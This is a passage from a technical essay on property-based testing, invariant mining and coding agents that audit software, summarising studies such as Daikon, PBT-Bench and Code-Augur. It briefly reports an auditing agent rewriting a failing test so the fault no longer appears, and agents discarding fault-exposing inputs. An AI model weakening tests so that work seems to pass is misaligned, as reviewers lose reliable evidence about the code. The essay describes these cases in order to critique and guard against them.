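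That figure compares single tests, and a property-based test does far more work than a unit test that runs the code once. The figure doesn't show that an hour spent on properties finds 50 times as many faults as an hour spent on examples. The planted faults may also have been unusually easy to detect. Tests that looked for exceptions, checked types or checked that an item was in a collection were more than 19 times as effective as other kinds of property-based test. Checks for exceptions and types are easy to pass, so their effectiveness suggests that many of the planted faults caused crashes or plainly wrong kinds of output. `my_sort` raises no exception and returns a list, as it should, so neither check would catch its fault.

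Ravi and Coblenz also found that 76% of the faults their tests detected appeared within the first 20 inputs. This is weak evidence for short runs because it excludes faults that no test detected, which are likely to include the ones that few inputs trigger.

People mostly write properties when a good one is easy to see. Comparisons with a reference were the most common kind both at Jane Street, where 17 of the 30 interviewees used them, and in de Oliveira's sample of Python tests, where they made up 30%. The next most common in that sample were invariants (17%), results that are easier to check than to compute (16%) and round trips (14%). The boundaries between these categories are blurry, and the two people who sorted the tests agreed only moderately before discussing their differences. Most tests cover little code. *The Hypothesis Corpus* (DeVoe, 2026) collected 28,928 tests from 1,529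 projects and found that a test runs about 30 lines of the project's code on average, although some run whole programs.

Sixteen of the 30 Jane Street developers said that working out properties slowed them down. One described the most common failure as "not knowing what properties to test". Another could tell at a glance whether a particular output was acceptable but struggled to turn that judgement into a rule. These were mostly experienced users who liked the method, and the interviewers do research on it, so newcomers probably find properties harder to work out than these developers reported. Templates help only a little. Hypothesis includes a tool called Ghostwriter that writes simple property-based tests automatically, but de Oliveira and colleagues judged that it could have fully produced only 37 of 203 real tests of the kinds it supports.

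Generators cause as much trouble as properties. Of 213 questions about Hypothesis on the programming forum Stack Overflow, 37% concerned how to generate the right data. At Jane Street, many developers preferred generators derived automatically from the data's type, but these don't account for conditions like "this tree must be in order". Eleven of the 30 developers admitted that they didn't think as hard as they should about whether their tests were thorough enough. One recalled a bug that reached published code because the generator never produced the case the developer had in mind. Seven checked their tests by deliberately adding bugs to their code.

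Even so, ten of the interviewees said that property-based tests had found bugs their other methods had missed. Eighteen also valued properties in code review. One dreaded reading 10,000 lines of example tests and found that a short property gave much more confidence. That benefit may matter more when an agent has written both the code and thousands of lines of tests, as long as the reviewer checks the generator as well as the property.

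### Where the method fails

A property-based test needs to give the same result each time it runs on the same input. Otherwise, a shrinker can't tell whether a simpler input passed because it doesn't trigger the fault or because the fault happened not to appear. Hypothesis therefore reruns a failing input before reporting it. alexwlchan explains in *Why does Hypothesis try the same example three times before failing?* that the first run finds the failure, the second checks that it is repeatable and the third reports it. Code that depends on the clock, on the timing of parallel tasks or on data left over from an earlier call often fails this check. Goldstein and colleagues cite a report from Dropbox in which timing made tests unreliable and long sequences of timed operations were hard to shrink. Programmers can sometimes fix the problem by resetting the data before each run, or by having the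 test control the clock and any random numbers.

Outside systems cause similar difficulties. A test that sends an email, charges a card or changes a shared database can't safely run 100 times with random data. Network calls are also slow, and Jane Street developers allowed their property-based tests between 50 milliseconds and 30 seconds. Developers usually replace the outside system with a simple imitation, but the test then doesn't cover cases where the real system behaves differently.

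The method also helps little when nobody can state a property. One Jane Street developer described a server whose "nuanced behavior" didn't fit any logical rule, and no reference program existed to compare it with. A programmer can still test that such code never crashes, as seven of the interviewees did for some of their code, but much incorrect code doesn't crash. Example tests remain useful here because a person can often judge a single output without being able to say what makes every output right.

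## Mining invariants from code that already exists

Most programs come without a written specification, and many of the Jane Street developers found that working out properties slowed them down. Specification mining tries to infer likely invariants or rules of use automatically from existing code, its runs or its documentation. But a program's runs show what it does, which isn't always what it should do.

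### How Daikon finds invariants

Daikon, the most widely used tool of this kind, records a program's runs and reports conditions that held every time. Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues (2001), in *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution*, describe how it works:

1. Daikon adds code to the program that records the values of variables at chosen points, usually where a function starts and where it returns. The program then runs on its existing tests.
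2. Daikon applies a fixed list of conditions to every variable, pair or triple of variables that they fit. The list includes x ≠ 0, a ≤ x ≤ b, x < y, y = ax + b and "this list is in order". Daikon also treats some quantities, such as the length of a list or the sum of its elements, as extra variables.
3. It checks each condition against the recorded values and drops it at the first counterexample.
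4. For many of the surviving conditions, it estimates the probability that they would hold by chance, and reports them only if that probability is below a set limit.

By 2007, the list had grown to 75 kinds of condition (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants*).

To see how the chance calculation works, suppose the recorded values of x lie in a range of r whole numbers that includes 0, but x is never 0. If all r values are equally likely, one value misses 0 with probability 1 − 1/r, and s independent values all miss it with probability

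(1 − 1/r)ˢ

If x ranges from −5 to 4, then r = 10. The probability that 0 is missing from 20 values by chance is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so its absence could easily be a coincidence. After 44 values, the probability falls just below 1%, the limit used in the 2001 paper. For real use, Ernst and colleagues recommend a much lower limit, because a tool that checks millions of conditions would otherwise report thousands of coincidences.

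The calculation can mislead when the values aren't independent. In Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues (1999), an earlier version of the paper, Daikon analysed a program that adds up an array of numbers. It ran the program on 100 random arrays, whose first elements ranged from −99 to 96 and were never 0. That makes r = 196, and the probability of missing 0 by chance in 100 values is about 60%. Daikon therefore did not report "never 0" as a condition at the start of the program. But it did report it inside the loop, where it had recorded 1,107 values and the probability comes to about 0.35%. Those values came from the same 100 arrays, with each first element recorded again on every pass through the loop. The developers later changed Daikon to count each value once.

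Even a correct calculation doesn't show that a condition holds for all inputs. In the same experiment, Daikon correctly reported that the result equals the sum of the array. It also reported that the array has between 7 and 13 elements, which was true only because the tests used arrays of those lengths.

### Rules about the order of calls

Some rules concern the order in which a program calls functions. A network server, for example, must create a socket (an endpoint for communication), bind it to an address, listen for connections, accept them and finally close the socket. *Mining Specifications* (Ammons, Bodík and Larus, 2002) describes how to infer rules like this from recorded calls.

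Their tool groups calls that share a value, such as all the calls that use one socket. It replaces the socket's number with a general name so it can compare groups from different runs. It then learns a state machine from the groups, which is a map of which call can follow which, with a weight for how often each step occurs. Finally, it removes steps that are rarely part of a sequence, and a person checks the result.

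Removing rare steps should keep mistakes out of the rules, on the principle that "common behavior is often correct behavior". In the socket example, a bug makes the program return early under a rare condition and leave the socket open. Most runs close the socket, so the tool can learn the rule from them. A verifier that checks every path through the program could then find the bug.

But mistakes aren't always rare. Ammons and colleagues tested the tool on programs for the X11 windowing system, hoping to recover a documented rule about copying and pasting. So many programs broke the rule that the tool couldn't learn it from the full set of recordings. An expert then started with one program and added others one at a time, inspecting any that didn't fit the rule learned so far. Of the 15 programs added, 11 didn't fit: six because the mined rule was still too narrow, three because they were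 harmless exceptions, and only two because they had bugs.

The principle may be even less reliable in a codebase written mostly by one coding agent, because the agent could repeat a mistake until it becomes the common behaviour.

### Learning a fault as a rule

Mining can report invariants that the code doesn't always satisfy. For example, the function `my_sort` loses repeated elements. If Daikon records runs of `my_sort` only on lists without repeats, Daikon can report that the output is as long as the input. This rule is correct for sorting, but `my_sort` breaks it on inputs such as `[3, 1, 3]`.

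If the recorded runs include lists with repeats, `my_sort` breaks the rule while Daikon is still inferring invariants. Daikon then drops that rule and keeps a weaker one, that the output is never longer than the input. The weaker rule allows the fault, so a later check of the length will not catch it.

Mining buggy code can also produce a rule that correct code breaks. The output of `my_sort` never contains repeats, so Daikon can also report that it is always strictly increasing. A correct function breaks this rule when it returns `[1, 3, 3]` for `[3, 1, 3]`.

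| Runs used for mining | Mined rules | `my_sort` on `[3, 1, 3]` | Correct sort on `[3, 1, 3]` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `my_sort`, no repeats | Same length; strictly increasing | Breaks the length rule | Breaks the order rule |
| `my_sort`, some repeats | Output no longer than input; strictly increasing | Passes | Breaks the order rule |
| Correct sort, some repeats | Same length; in order | Breaks the length rule | Passes |

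More varied tests usually improve mined invariants by removing those that held only by coincidence. When the code is faulty, however, they can also remove the invariant that would have exposed the fault.

Daikon could not have inferred the full specification of sorting, even from runs of a correct sorting function. Its 2001 list of possible invariants doesn't include the output being a rearrangement of the input, so Daikon could report that the two had the same length and sum, but not that they had the same elements.

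### Rules proposed by language models

A language model can also use clues about the code's purpose, such as names, comments and documentation. For example, the name `my_sort` suggests that the function should keep every element, even if it drops some when run.

*ClassInvGen* (Sun, Agashe and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to propose invariants for C++ classes, which combine data with the functions that operate on it. The model also writes sequences of calls to exercise each class, without specifying the expected results. The tool checks each proposed invariant before and after every public function call. If an invariant fails, the model gets up to three attempts to repair it before the tool discards it.

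On nine standard data structures, 77% of the unfiltered invariants and all of the filtered ones passed a separate set of unit tests. The invariants also caught 118 of 1,057 small planted faults that the unit tests had missed (11.2%). One of these faults changed a hash table setting from 0.75 to −0.75, which broke the invariant that the setting must be positive.

The model's results were more mixed on a large class from Z3, a widely used theorem prover. It wrote 56 invariants, and one of Z3's main authors judged 11 distinct ones to be correct and useful. Two of those matched invariants that the developers had written but the model had not seen. Among the others, two were wrong, and most of the rest were repeats or too obvious to be useful.

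*Template-Free Dynamic Invariant Detection* (Arvan, Ernst and Kellogg, 2026) compares Daikon with Oca, the authors' tool for Java. Oca uses a language model to propose conditions instead of taking them from a fixed list, then checks them by running the project's tests. For a function that converts data from one type to another, Oca reported that data already of a suitable type is returned unchanged. Daikon reported only that the function does not change one field.

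| | Daikon | Oca |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled invariants that held in the runs but not in general | 76% | 18% |
| Real bugs exposed when the invariants served as properties in property-based tests | 4 of 25 | 9 of 25 |
| Total running time | 2,817 minutes | 566 minutes |

Daikon's 76% may not apply to other projects. Ernst and colleagues reported in 2007 that a verifier could prove over 95% of Daikon's invariants for a set of Java programs, so its precision probably depends heavily on the programs and their tests. One weakness of Oca is that it keeps any condition that the tests evaluate at least once and never find false, with no equivalent of Daikon's chance calculation. Oca also missed most of the 25 bugs.

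*SemLoc* (2026) used invariants to locate faults. The faulty line ranked first in 32.2% of programs with conditions written by language models, compared with 3.8% with Daikon's. But the models were given the failing tests, while Daikon used only passing ones, so the gap isn't due only to the models' better grasp of the code's purpose.

Using language models to propose invariants doesn't remove the risk of mistaking a bug for intended behavior, because ClassInvGen and Oca both discard conditions that the program violates. If a model correctly proposes that `my_sort` must preserve the length of the list, a test on `[3, 1, 3]` will eliminate the proposal because the buggy function violates it. The ClassInvGen experiment couldn't reveal this problem, since Sun and colleagues fixed the bugs they found in the data structures before running it.

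The alternative is to treat a broken rule as a possible bug. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) do this in *LLM-Based Invariant Testing for Software Functional Bugs*, using rules that a model derives from a library's documentation. A developer then has to confirm each bug.

### Investigating broken rules

*CODE-AUGUR* (Luo, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to security. An agent searches a project for flaws that an attacker could exploit. When it decides that a piece of code is safe, it writes the assumption behind that decision into the code as an invariant. A fuzzer, a program that runs code on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs, then tries to break the invariant. If it succeeds, the agent investigates whether the code has a bug or the invariant was too strict.

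In one example, a colour-management library stores the number of colour channels in two places. The code checks that the numbers agree, but a special format skips the check. An agent could easily see the check and conclude that the code is safe, whereas a fuzzer can find a file where the numbers are 13 and 1. The mismatch does no harm at first, but it can later make the program read past the end of a four-byte block of memory.

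Luo and colleagues compared Code-Augur with the coding agent Claude Code on two benchmarks, with both running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Code-Augur found 117 bugs and Claude Code found 80. Of the 63 bugs already known, Code-Augur found 41 and Claude Code found 42. Code-Augur's advantage came from additional bugs, where it found 76 and Claude Code found 38.

Several things make that advantage hard to interpret. Code-Augur cost about $45 per audit, compared with $16 for Claude Code. Nearly half of Code-Augur's additional bugs came from four versions of one program, the GPS software gpsd. The count also treated bugs at different places in the code as separate, so a single cause could count more than once. Still, the fuzzer exposed 45 of the 117 bugs by breaking an invariant, which suggests that writing the assumptions down helped.

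Outside the benchmarks, Code-Augur found 22 previously unknown vulnerabilities in seven open-source projects, and developers have fixed or confirmed 16 of them. The experiments did not include deliberately hidden flaws, so they don't show how well the method would work against an agent trying to conceal one.

One invariant in gpsd remained useful long after the audit. It required the number of visible satellites to be no greater than the number that the program had room for. A malicious message could break it by claiming too many satellites. Luo and colleagues traced the invariant through four months of later changes:

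- The developers' first fix limited the count in one function. The invariant still failed because other parts of the program continued to store the unlimited number.
- Later fixes limited the count in about ten places where it entered the program.
- The invariant then failed on a legitimate input, because one type of receiver can report 230 satellites and the program had room for only 184. The developers raised the limit.

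### Checking an agent's change against the previous version

Mined invariants are weak evidence about code an agent has just written. If they come from the new code's own runs, the code will satisfy them on those runs whether or not it does the task.

Mined invariants can still help a reviewer by summarising what the code does. A reviewer who reads that a sorting function's output is "never longer than the input" should wonder why it can be shorter. Ernst and colleagues describe a similar case, in which two programmers used Daikon while adding a feature to an uncommented 563-line C program. The programmers expected one index always to be smaller than another, but Daikon reported that the two could be equal. They investigated and found that the program could run past the end of an array, an error that had apparently gone unnoticed despite 5,542 tests. But someone has to spot the odd invariant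 in a long list, and in the *SemLoc* experiment Daikon produced an average of 78 invariants per program.

Mined invariants are more useful when an agent changes code that already works, because the previous version can supply rules to compare the new one against. A reviewer can mine invariants from both versions on the same inputs and check whether the task explains each difference. Daikon includes a tool that lists the differences.

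Suppose a project sorts lists with `sorted(xs)`, and an agent asked to make the code faster replaces this with `sorted(set(xs))`. The new version no longer preserves the length of lists with repeats. Nothing in the task explains that difference, so the reviewer should reject the change.

If a change should leave every output the same, comparing the outputs of the two versions is simpler and stricter than checking invariants. Invariants are more useful when some behaviour is supposed to change. For example, if the task is to make a sort function use descending order, most outputs will differ from the old ones, but each should still be the same length as its input.

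The programmers in the C experiment checked their change this way. Most invariants stayed the same, which suggested that they had not broken anything else. One difference confirmed that the new feature worked as intended. The existing function moved an index forward by one place, while the new function moved it by at least two. The experiment covered one small program and a change made by people, so it is only modest evidence of how well the method would work on agents' changes.

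A difference is a reason to investigate, but the new version isn't necessarily wrong. If the old code was `my_sort`, a correct replacement would keep repeated elements and so break the rule that outputs are strictly increasing. As with property-based tests, a passing result proves little if the inputs are too narrow. For example, `sorted(xs)` and `sorted(set(xs))` return the same output on every list without repeats. The agent whose change is under review therefore shouldn't choose the inputs.

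## Having an agent look for faults in existing code

Daikon and similar tools describe what a program does. A coding agent can also read the documentation, infer what the program should do, and write property-based tests to check whether it does. Researchers have tried this mostly on established software. Their audits give some idea of how often an agent's reports are right and how many faults it misses, and both matter just as much for new code.

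### From documentation to bug report

Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, describe an agent that audits Python code. It is a long prompt for the coding agent Claude Code, and the Hypothesis developers have released a version of it as a ready-made command. The user names a file, module or function, and the agent works through six steps:

1. It finds out what kind of target it has.
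2. It reads the code and documentation.
3. It proposes properties. The prompt allows only those with explicit support in the documentation, the comments or the way other code uses the function. The agent also reads the calling code to learn which inputs are valid.
4. It writes Hypothesis tests for the most promising properties.
5. It runs the tests. When one fails, it considers whether the failure is repeatable, whether real callers could pass such an input, and whether the code was ever supposed to have the property. If it decides that the failure is a false alarm, it goes back and revises the test. When a test passes, it checks that the test demands something of the code.
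6. It reports each remaining failure with the test, a short script that reproduces the problem and sometimes a suggested fix.

Maaz and colleagues describe a run in which the agent checked its passing tests and noticed that it had wrapped a whole test in a block that caught errors, so the test could not fail. Without the block, the test failed and exposed a real bug.

Revising a failing test is riskier, because the easiest way to make it pass is to stop generating the input that causes the failure. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) later ran the same agent on ten large programs in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*. In one session, the agent reported that a PyTorch function failed when there were no dimensions to rearrange. Its final test no longer made such calls, so anyone who kept only the test would have missed the fault.

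The prompt's own examples need care too. One property it recommends is `set(sort(x)) == set(x)`, which `my_sort` would pass.

### A hundred Python packages

Maaz and colleagues ran the agent, using Claude Opus 4.1, on 933 modules from 100 packages. They chose 15 packages from Python's standard library and 15 other well-known ones, and drew the remaining 70 at random from the 5,000 most downloaded. The agent produced 984 bug reports, with at least one for 84% of the modules. The runs cost $5,474, or $5.56 per report.

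To estimate how many reports were valid, two of the researchers each judged the same 50, drawn at random from the 80% that Claude had scored highest on a first, rough scale. After discussing their disagreements, they judged 56% valid, and 32% both valid and worth reporting to the maintainers. With a sample this small, the true share of valid reports could plausibly be from 42% to 70%.

The two researchers often disagreed at first. They measured their agreement with kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

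κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of reports on which they agreed, and pₑ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Their kappa was 0.31. If each had called half of the reports valid, pₑ would be 0.5, and they would have agreed on only about 66% of them. So even with a failing input, it is often hard to tell whether code is wrong, at least for people who don't maintain it.

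Dividing $5.56 by 56% gives $9.93 per valid bug. Maaz and colleagues regard this as an upper bound for developers who know their code and can point the agent at the right places. But the sample left out the lowest-scored fifth of the reports. If none of those were valid, the cost would be about $12.40. More importantly, the figure covers only the model's fees. In a later phase, Maaz and colleagues paid three experts to review the most serious reports. The review took an average of one hour per bug and must have cost far more than finding the bugs.

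Ranking the reports saves some of that time. The researchers used what they learned from the 50 reports to write a stricter 15-point scale, and Claude scored all the reports again. Of the 21 that got full marks, 18 were valid and 17 were also worth reporting. Those 21 are a good place for a busy maintainer to start, but if around half of the 984 reports were valid, hundreds of reports of real bugs scored lower.

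### Negative numbers in NumPy and Easter on a weekday

Maaz and colleagues picked five interesting reports and sent them to the projects' maintainers. One concerned NumPy, Python's main library for numerical work. Its `numpy.random.wald` function draws random numbers from the Wald distribution, which contains only positive numbers. The agent tested whether every number drawn was positive and found some were negative. The function was subtracting nearly equal numbers, which can lose most of the accurate digits. The agent's suggested fix was wrong, so the researchers wrote their own and the maintainers merged it. Its relative error was nearly ten orders of magnitude smaller than that of the original calculation.

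Other faults were simpler. A function in a toolkit for Amazon's cloud service was supposed to split a dictionary into chunks, but returned the first chunk over and over. The agent caught this with a round-trip test, which checked that the chunks could be put back together into the original. Another function gave every list the same hash, a short code that should differ from one input to another.

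Maintainers rejected only one of the five reports, the one about python-dateutil's `easter` function, although they agreed that the function's intended behaviour was confusing. The agent also misjudged the developers' intent when it raised a false alarm about the `requests` library. The library's `LookupDict` class builds on Python's dictionary type, so the agent expected it to behave like a dictionary. Someone had made the same complaint in 2022, and a maintainer had replied that the class was never meant to behave like one.

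Popular packages like NumPy have their own tests, and people review changes to them, so the agent found faults that both had missed. The faults that reviewers had caught were already gone, so this doesn't show that property-based tests beat human review. A reviewer asked to spend an hour on `numpy.random.wald` might have found the problem too. The agent also read the code before testing it, and a careful reader could have spotted the repeated chunk without running anything. The experiment had no agent that only read the code, so its results don't show how much the properties contributed and how much the reading did.

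### Finding planted faults

When an agent searches real packages for faults, nobody knows how many it missed. *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by planting 365 faults in 40 Python libraries. A language model proposed the faults and the researchers reviewed them. Each fault breaks a documented rule, lies at least two function calls below the library's public interface, and leaves the library's own tests passing. The agent receives the faulty library and its documentation, with no hint about what is wrong.

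A fault counts as found if one of the agent's tests fails on the faulty library and passes once the researchers remove only that fault. A test based on a mistaken property would fail both times, so it doesn't count.

Jing and colleagues gave each model two kinds of instructions. The open-ended version asked for a test that fails because of a bug. The other told the model to use Hypothesis, described common kinds of property, and asked for at least five tests covering the documented rules. These are some of the results:

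| Model | Faults found, open-ended request | Faults found, asked for properties | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7% | 83.4% | +6.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.3% | 81.2% | +41.9 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 53.5% | 78.0% | +24.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.2% | 61.0% | −3.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 50.1% | 42.1% | −8.0 |

Opus 4.8 gained the most because, on the open-ended request, it usually stopped after exposing one fault. It found at least one fault in 97% of the problems but every fault in only 12%. In a further experiment, it did just as well (80.8%) with the instructions but without the description of kinds of property, though weaker models did benefit from the description. The instructions covered both using Hypothesis and checking the whole documentation, so the gain may come more from thoroughness than from properties.

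The open-ended column also weakens the case for properties a little. No agent used Hypothesis there, so all the tests were example tests. Sonnet 4.6 still found three-quarters of the faults, even though the researchers had chosen faults that suit property-based testing. The two approaches missed different faults. Sonnet 4.6 reliably found 87% of the faults with properties, and 95% when the researchers added the results of its example tests.

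The two kinds of test also missed faults for different reasons. When example tests missed a fault, the expected value was wrong in 59% of the sampled failures, and the few chosen inputs didn't trigger the fault in 32%. When properties missed one, the problem was usually the generator. In 31% of the sampled failures, the agent used `assume()` to discard the inputs that would have exposed the fault, and in another 31% it drew values from the wrong range. One of the hardest faults appeared only in a configuration file that splits a single table into three or more interleaved sections, which a generator will hardly ever produce unless designed to.

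These percentages don't apply directly to ordinary bugs. Jing and colleagues left out faults that depend on files, networks or the clock, which property-based tests handle badly. They also dropped problems that two of the models had solved completely, which made the benchmark harder.

### What each percentage is good for

The 56% from the Python packages and the 42% to 83% from PBT-Bench measure different things:

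- **Precision** is the share of reports that are right.
- **Recall** is the share of existing faults that the agent finds.

An agent can do well on precision and badly on recall, or the reverse. If it reports a single obvious bug in a program that has 20, its precision is 100% and its recall is 5%. Maaz and colleagues could measure only precision, because nobody knows how many faults the 100 packages they tested contain. PBT-Bench measures recall, but its main score does not penalise false alarms. The benchmark also can't show whether a maintainer would care about the faults.

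Precision matters to the person who has to read the reports. Recall matters to someone deciding whether to accept code in which the agent found nothing. Suppose that 30% of changes contain a fault, and that an audit finds the fault with probability r and never raises a false alarm. After an audit with no findings, the chance that the change is faulty is

0.3(1 − r) / (0.3(1 − r) + 0.7)

With recall r at 83%, a clean result lowers the chance of a fault from 30% to about 7%. With r at 42%, it lowers the chance only to about 20%. The 30% starting figure is made up, and the recall on real changes is unknown, so the calculation shows only how much the value of a clean result depends on recall.

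### Databases, compilers and other large programs

Python libraries are easy to test because a test can call a function directly. Naziri and colleagues tried the agent on ten programs of five kinds: databases, compilers, deep learning libraries, system software and the engines that run language models. To test many of these, the agent had to generate valid text in another language, such as a database query or a C program. The researchers supplied a small piece of code to run each program and return its output, and the agent, using Claude Opus 5, wrote everything else.

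Maintainers have confirmed 109 of the 180 bug reports filed and rejected three, and the other 68 are awaiting an answer. Of the confirmed bugs, 65 were new, and maintainers have fixed 23 of these. Other people had independently reported the remaining 44 after the training cutoff of the model that found them.

The low rejection rate is due in large part to filtering. A language model first discarded apparent false alarms, and the researchers then read and reproduced every bug before reporting it. To measure how accurate the tests were without this filtering, two researchers classified 30 failures from another run of the agent's finished tests. Nine were real bugs (30%, with a plausible range of 17% to 48%). A team that treated every failing property as a bug would therefore probably be wrong more often than not.

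Of the 180 reported bugs, 156 were wrong results rather than crashes or hangs. One of these was in cronie, a job scheduler. According to its manual, `*/2` in the day-of-week field means every second day from Sunday, so Sunday, Tuesday, Thursday and Saturday. The agent wrote a 92-line Python model of the manual and compared its output with the times that cronie listed. Cronie had included midnight on a Monday, an error that a test can catch only by checking the listed times against the correct days.

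The agent usually got this knowledge from the documentation, which stated the property for 78% of its tests. It took the property from the code for another 14%, and properties taken from code can repeat the code's mistakes. Even a documented rule can be hard to test if the program's output doesn't show how the program applied it. Cronie's manual explains which lines of a schedule file are settings and which are jobs, but cronie's output doesn't show how it read a particular line. The agent got around this by writing 1,000 settings, the most that cronie allows, before the line it wanted to test, so that cronie would report an error if it read that line as another setting.

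Fuzzers designed for one kind of program did better than the agent at reaching unusual code and causing crashes. Naziri and colleagues ran each tool for 12 hours and measured how many of the program's branches (the alternative paths at each decision) it reached. On the compilers GCC and Clang, the agent's tests reached 73% to 79% as many branches as MetaMut, a compiler fuzzer. On the PostgreSQL database, they reached 85% as many as SQLancer, a database tester. MetaMut crashed the compilers in 23 different ways and the agent's tests in four, and no crash was found by both. On PyTorch, though, the agent reached more branches than either specialised fuzzer.

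The comparison of branches was somewhat unfair to the agent, because its tests covered only 30 features of each compiler and database while the fuzzers exercised the whole program. The comparison of crashes excluded the kind of bug the agent is best at finding, since most of the bugs it found don't cause crashes. Naziri and colleagues suggest having a fuzzer generate the inputs and a language model supply the properties.

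Similar evidence comes from Chrome's JavaScript engine, which Google tests with both a fuzzer and a bug-finding system based on a language model. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) reports that over six months the language model system found 45 vulnerabilities and the fuzzer 37, with an overlap of 25%. Further experiments put the overlap closer to 60%, but each tool could still find many vulnerabilities that the other couldn't.

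### Finding faults by reading the code

An agent can also look for faults without writing down any properties. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using a language model to find logic bugs, and the simplest methods worked best. In a logic bug, a program breaks a rule it is supposed to follow, often with no obvious sign of failure.

*Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives Claude Mythos 5's results on a test of 21 known bugs from four open-source projects, nine of them in the database SQLite. In one set of trials, the model had only the faulty source code. In the other, it also received the invariant that the bug broke.

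| Method | Bugs found from code alone | Bugs found with the invariant supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Code review by an agent | 11 | 20 |
| Informal proof, an argument that the code is correct with no verifier to check it | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with the model's help | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution, which works out inputs that lead to a given result | 0 | 2 confirmed, of 13 the model found by reading |

Fuzzing is the closest of these methods to the property-based testing that Maaz and colleagues used, though it isn't quite the same. It did poorly even with the correct invariant, which again suggests that results depend heavily on the generated inputs.

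On the other hand, giving the model the invariant nearly doubled the number of bugs it found by code review and more than doubled the number it found by informal proof. The model could find almost any of these bugs once it knew the invariant, so the hard part was working out the invariant. This is a good reason to write properties down, even if an agent only uses them to guide its reading and never runs them as tests. It is a weaker reason to have the agent infer them, since the model found only about half of the bugs from the code alone.

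Anthropic's scoring also favours reading the code. The model could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run, and a bug counted as found if any of them produced different results in the faulty and repaired versions. An auditor of new code has no repaired version to compare against, so a person or a property would have to identify which of the 1,000 outputs was wrong. A property can also be rerun after every later change, whereas a model has to review the code afresh. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* recommends combining the two by having the model write down its assumptions and then fuzzing them, much as Code-Augur does.

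Models are also quickly getting better at finding bugs by reading code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs from the code alone, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. PBT-Bench and the study of Python packages used older models, so their results may understate what an auditing agent can do now.

### Too many correct reports

False alarms have become less of a problem, at least for security flaws. Anthropic used its Mythos model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and CyberScoop reports that reviewers confirmed over 90% of the 1,752 serious findings they examined. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026), by the maintainer of radare2, a tool for analysing compiled programs, describes receiving 372 reports from Anthropic's scanner in one email. The maintainer tested them and spotted no false positives. However, these reports came with crash logs, which makes them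 much harder to dispute than a report about the date of Easter.

Even correct reports can overwhelm a project. Radare2 has over a million lines of code, one person maintains most of it as a hobby, and its policy is to fix known vulnerabilities within 24 hours. In *Bug Finding Considered Harmful?*, Keles (2026), a researcher in property-based testing, describes the same problem from the reporter's side. Keles filed more than 500 bug reports in a month and only once had to discuss with maintainers whether the behaviour was a bug. Checking a report took a quick look at a short piece of code, but fixing the bug could take anything from one line to several hundred, and there were usually several possible fixes.

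Keles doubts that every such bug is worth a maintainer's time, especially one that has gone unnoticed for ten years, and advises testers to report selectively. Security flaws are an exception, because attackers will look for them too. For everything else, Keles concludes that testing is most valuable while the software is still under development.

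## Checking newly generated code against properties

Coding agents are well placed to follow Keles's advice to test software during development, because they can fix a fault minutes after making it. But new code often has no manual, callers or earlier version to compare it with, so its properties have to come mostly from the task description. The model that wrote the code, a second model or the person who set the task can write these properties.

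### When the code and the property share a mistake

Antithesis (2026) gives an example in slides for a talk on model-written code. The speaker asked a model for a bin-packing function, which fits items of various sizes into bins of a fixed size. The model chose a fast approximation, which wasn't what the speaker wanted. According to its description, the function can use up to 11/9 of the minimum number of bins, plus one. The slides attribute the model's choice to a habit of filling gaps in a task with unstated assumptions.

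Suppose the user wanted the fewest possible bins. If the bins hold 10 and the items are 5, 4, 3, 3, 3 and 2, the approximation uses three bins: 5 + 4, 3 + 3 + 3, and 2. Two bins would be enough, with 5 + 3 + 2 in one and 4 + 3 + 3 in the other. Whether a property exposes this depends on what its writer knows:

| Who writes the property | A property they might write | Result on these items |
|---|---|---|
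| The author model, after writing the code | The number of bins is at most 11/9 of the minimum, plus one | Passes |
| A second model, told only to "pack these items into bins" | Every item is in exactly one bin, and no bin is too full | Passes |
| A person who wants the fewest bins | The number of bins equals the minimum found by trying every arrangement | Fails |

In the first row, the author model misread the task and made the same mistake in both the code and the property. More test inputs wouldn't expose this, since the code satisfies the property. The second model didn't copy the mistake, but the description gave it no reason to require the fewest bins. If the person had included that requirement in the description, the second model could have written the third property itself.

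Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much a model's own faulty code weakens the tests it writes afterwards. They had five models solve short programming problems, and for each problem they kept one wrong program whose fault was fairly hard to expose. The same model then wrote tests for it. The tests detected 14% of the faults when the model wrote them in the conversation that contained the faulty code, and 25% when it wrote them in a new conversation, seeing only the task description.

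Tests written from the task description alone detected more faults than tests written with the code visible. Asking the model to reason step by step, or to check its tests afterwards, didn't close this gap. When the model could already see the code, adding the description raised detection by only 1.9 percentage points, so the model was apparently inferring correct behaviour from the code. The description-only tests often reached the faulty behaviour less frequently than the others, so they probably detected more faults because their expected results were more often correct.

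These were example tests, the models were mostly small and cheap, and the researchers had removed the easiest faults, so neither percentage is a general detection rate. Starting a new conversation is still an easy precaution, but even those tests missed three-quarters of the faults, and a model that misreads a task once may well misread it again. Hiding the code can also make the tests worse when the code is correct. *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (2024) found that models wrote their best tests when given both the description and correct code.

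### Properties from a second model

A model working from the description has to find every requirement in it, and models used to be poor at this. In *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?* (Vikram, 2023), GPT-4 wrote correct tests for 21% of the properties in the documentation of 40 Python functions. *From Prompts to Properties* (2025) also used older models, and the properties they extracted left out 9–13% of the constraints.

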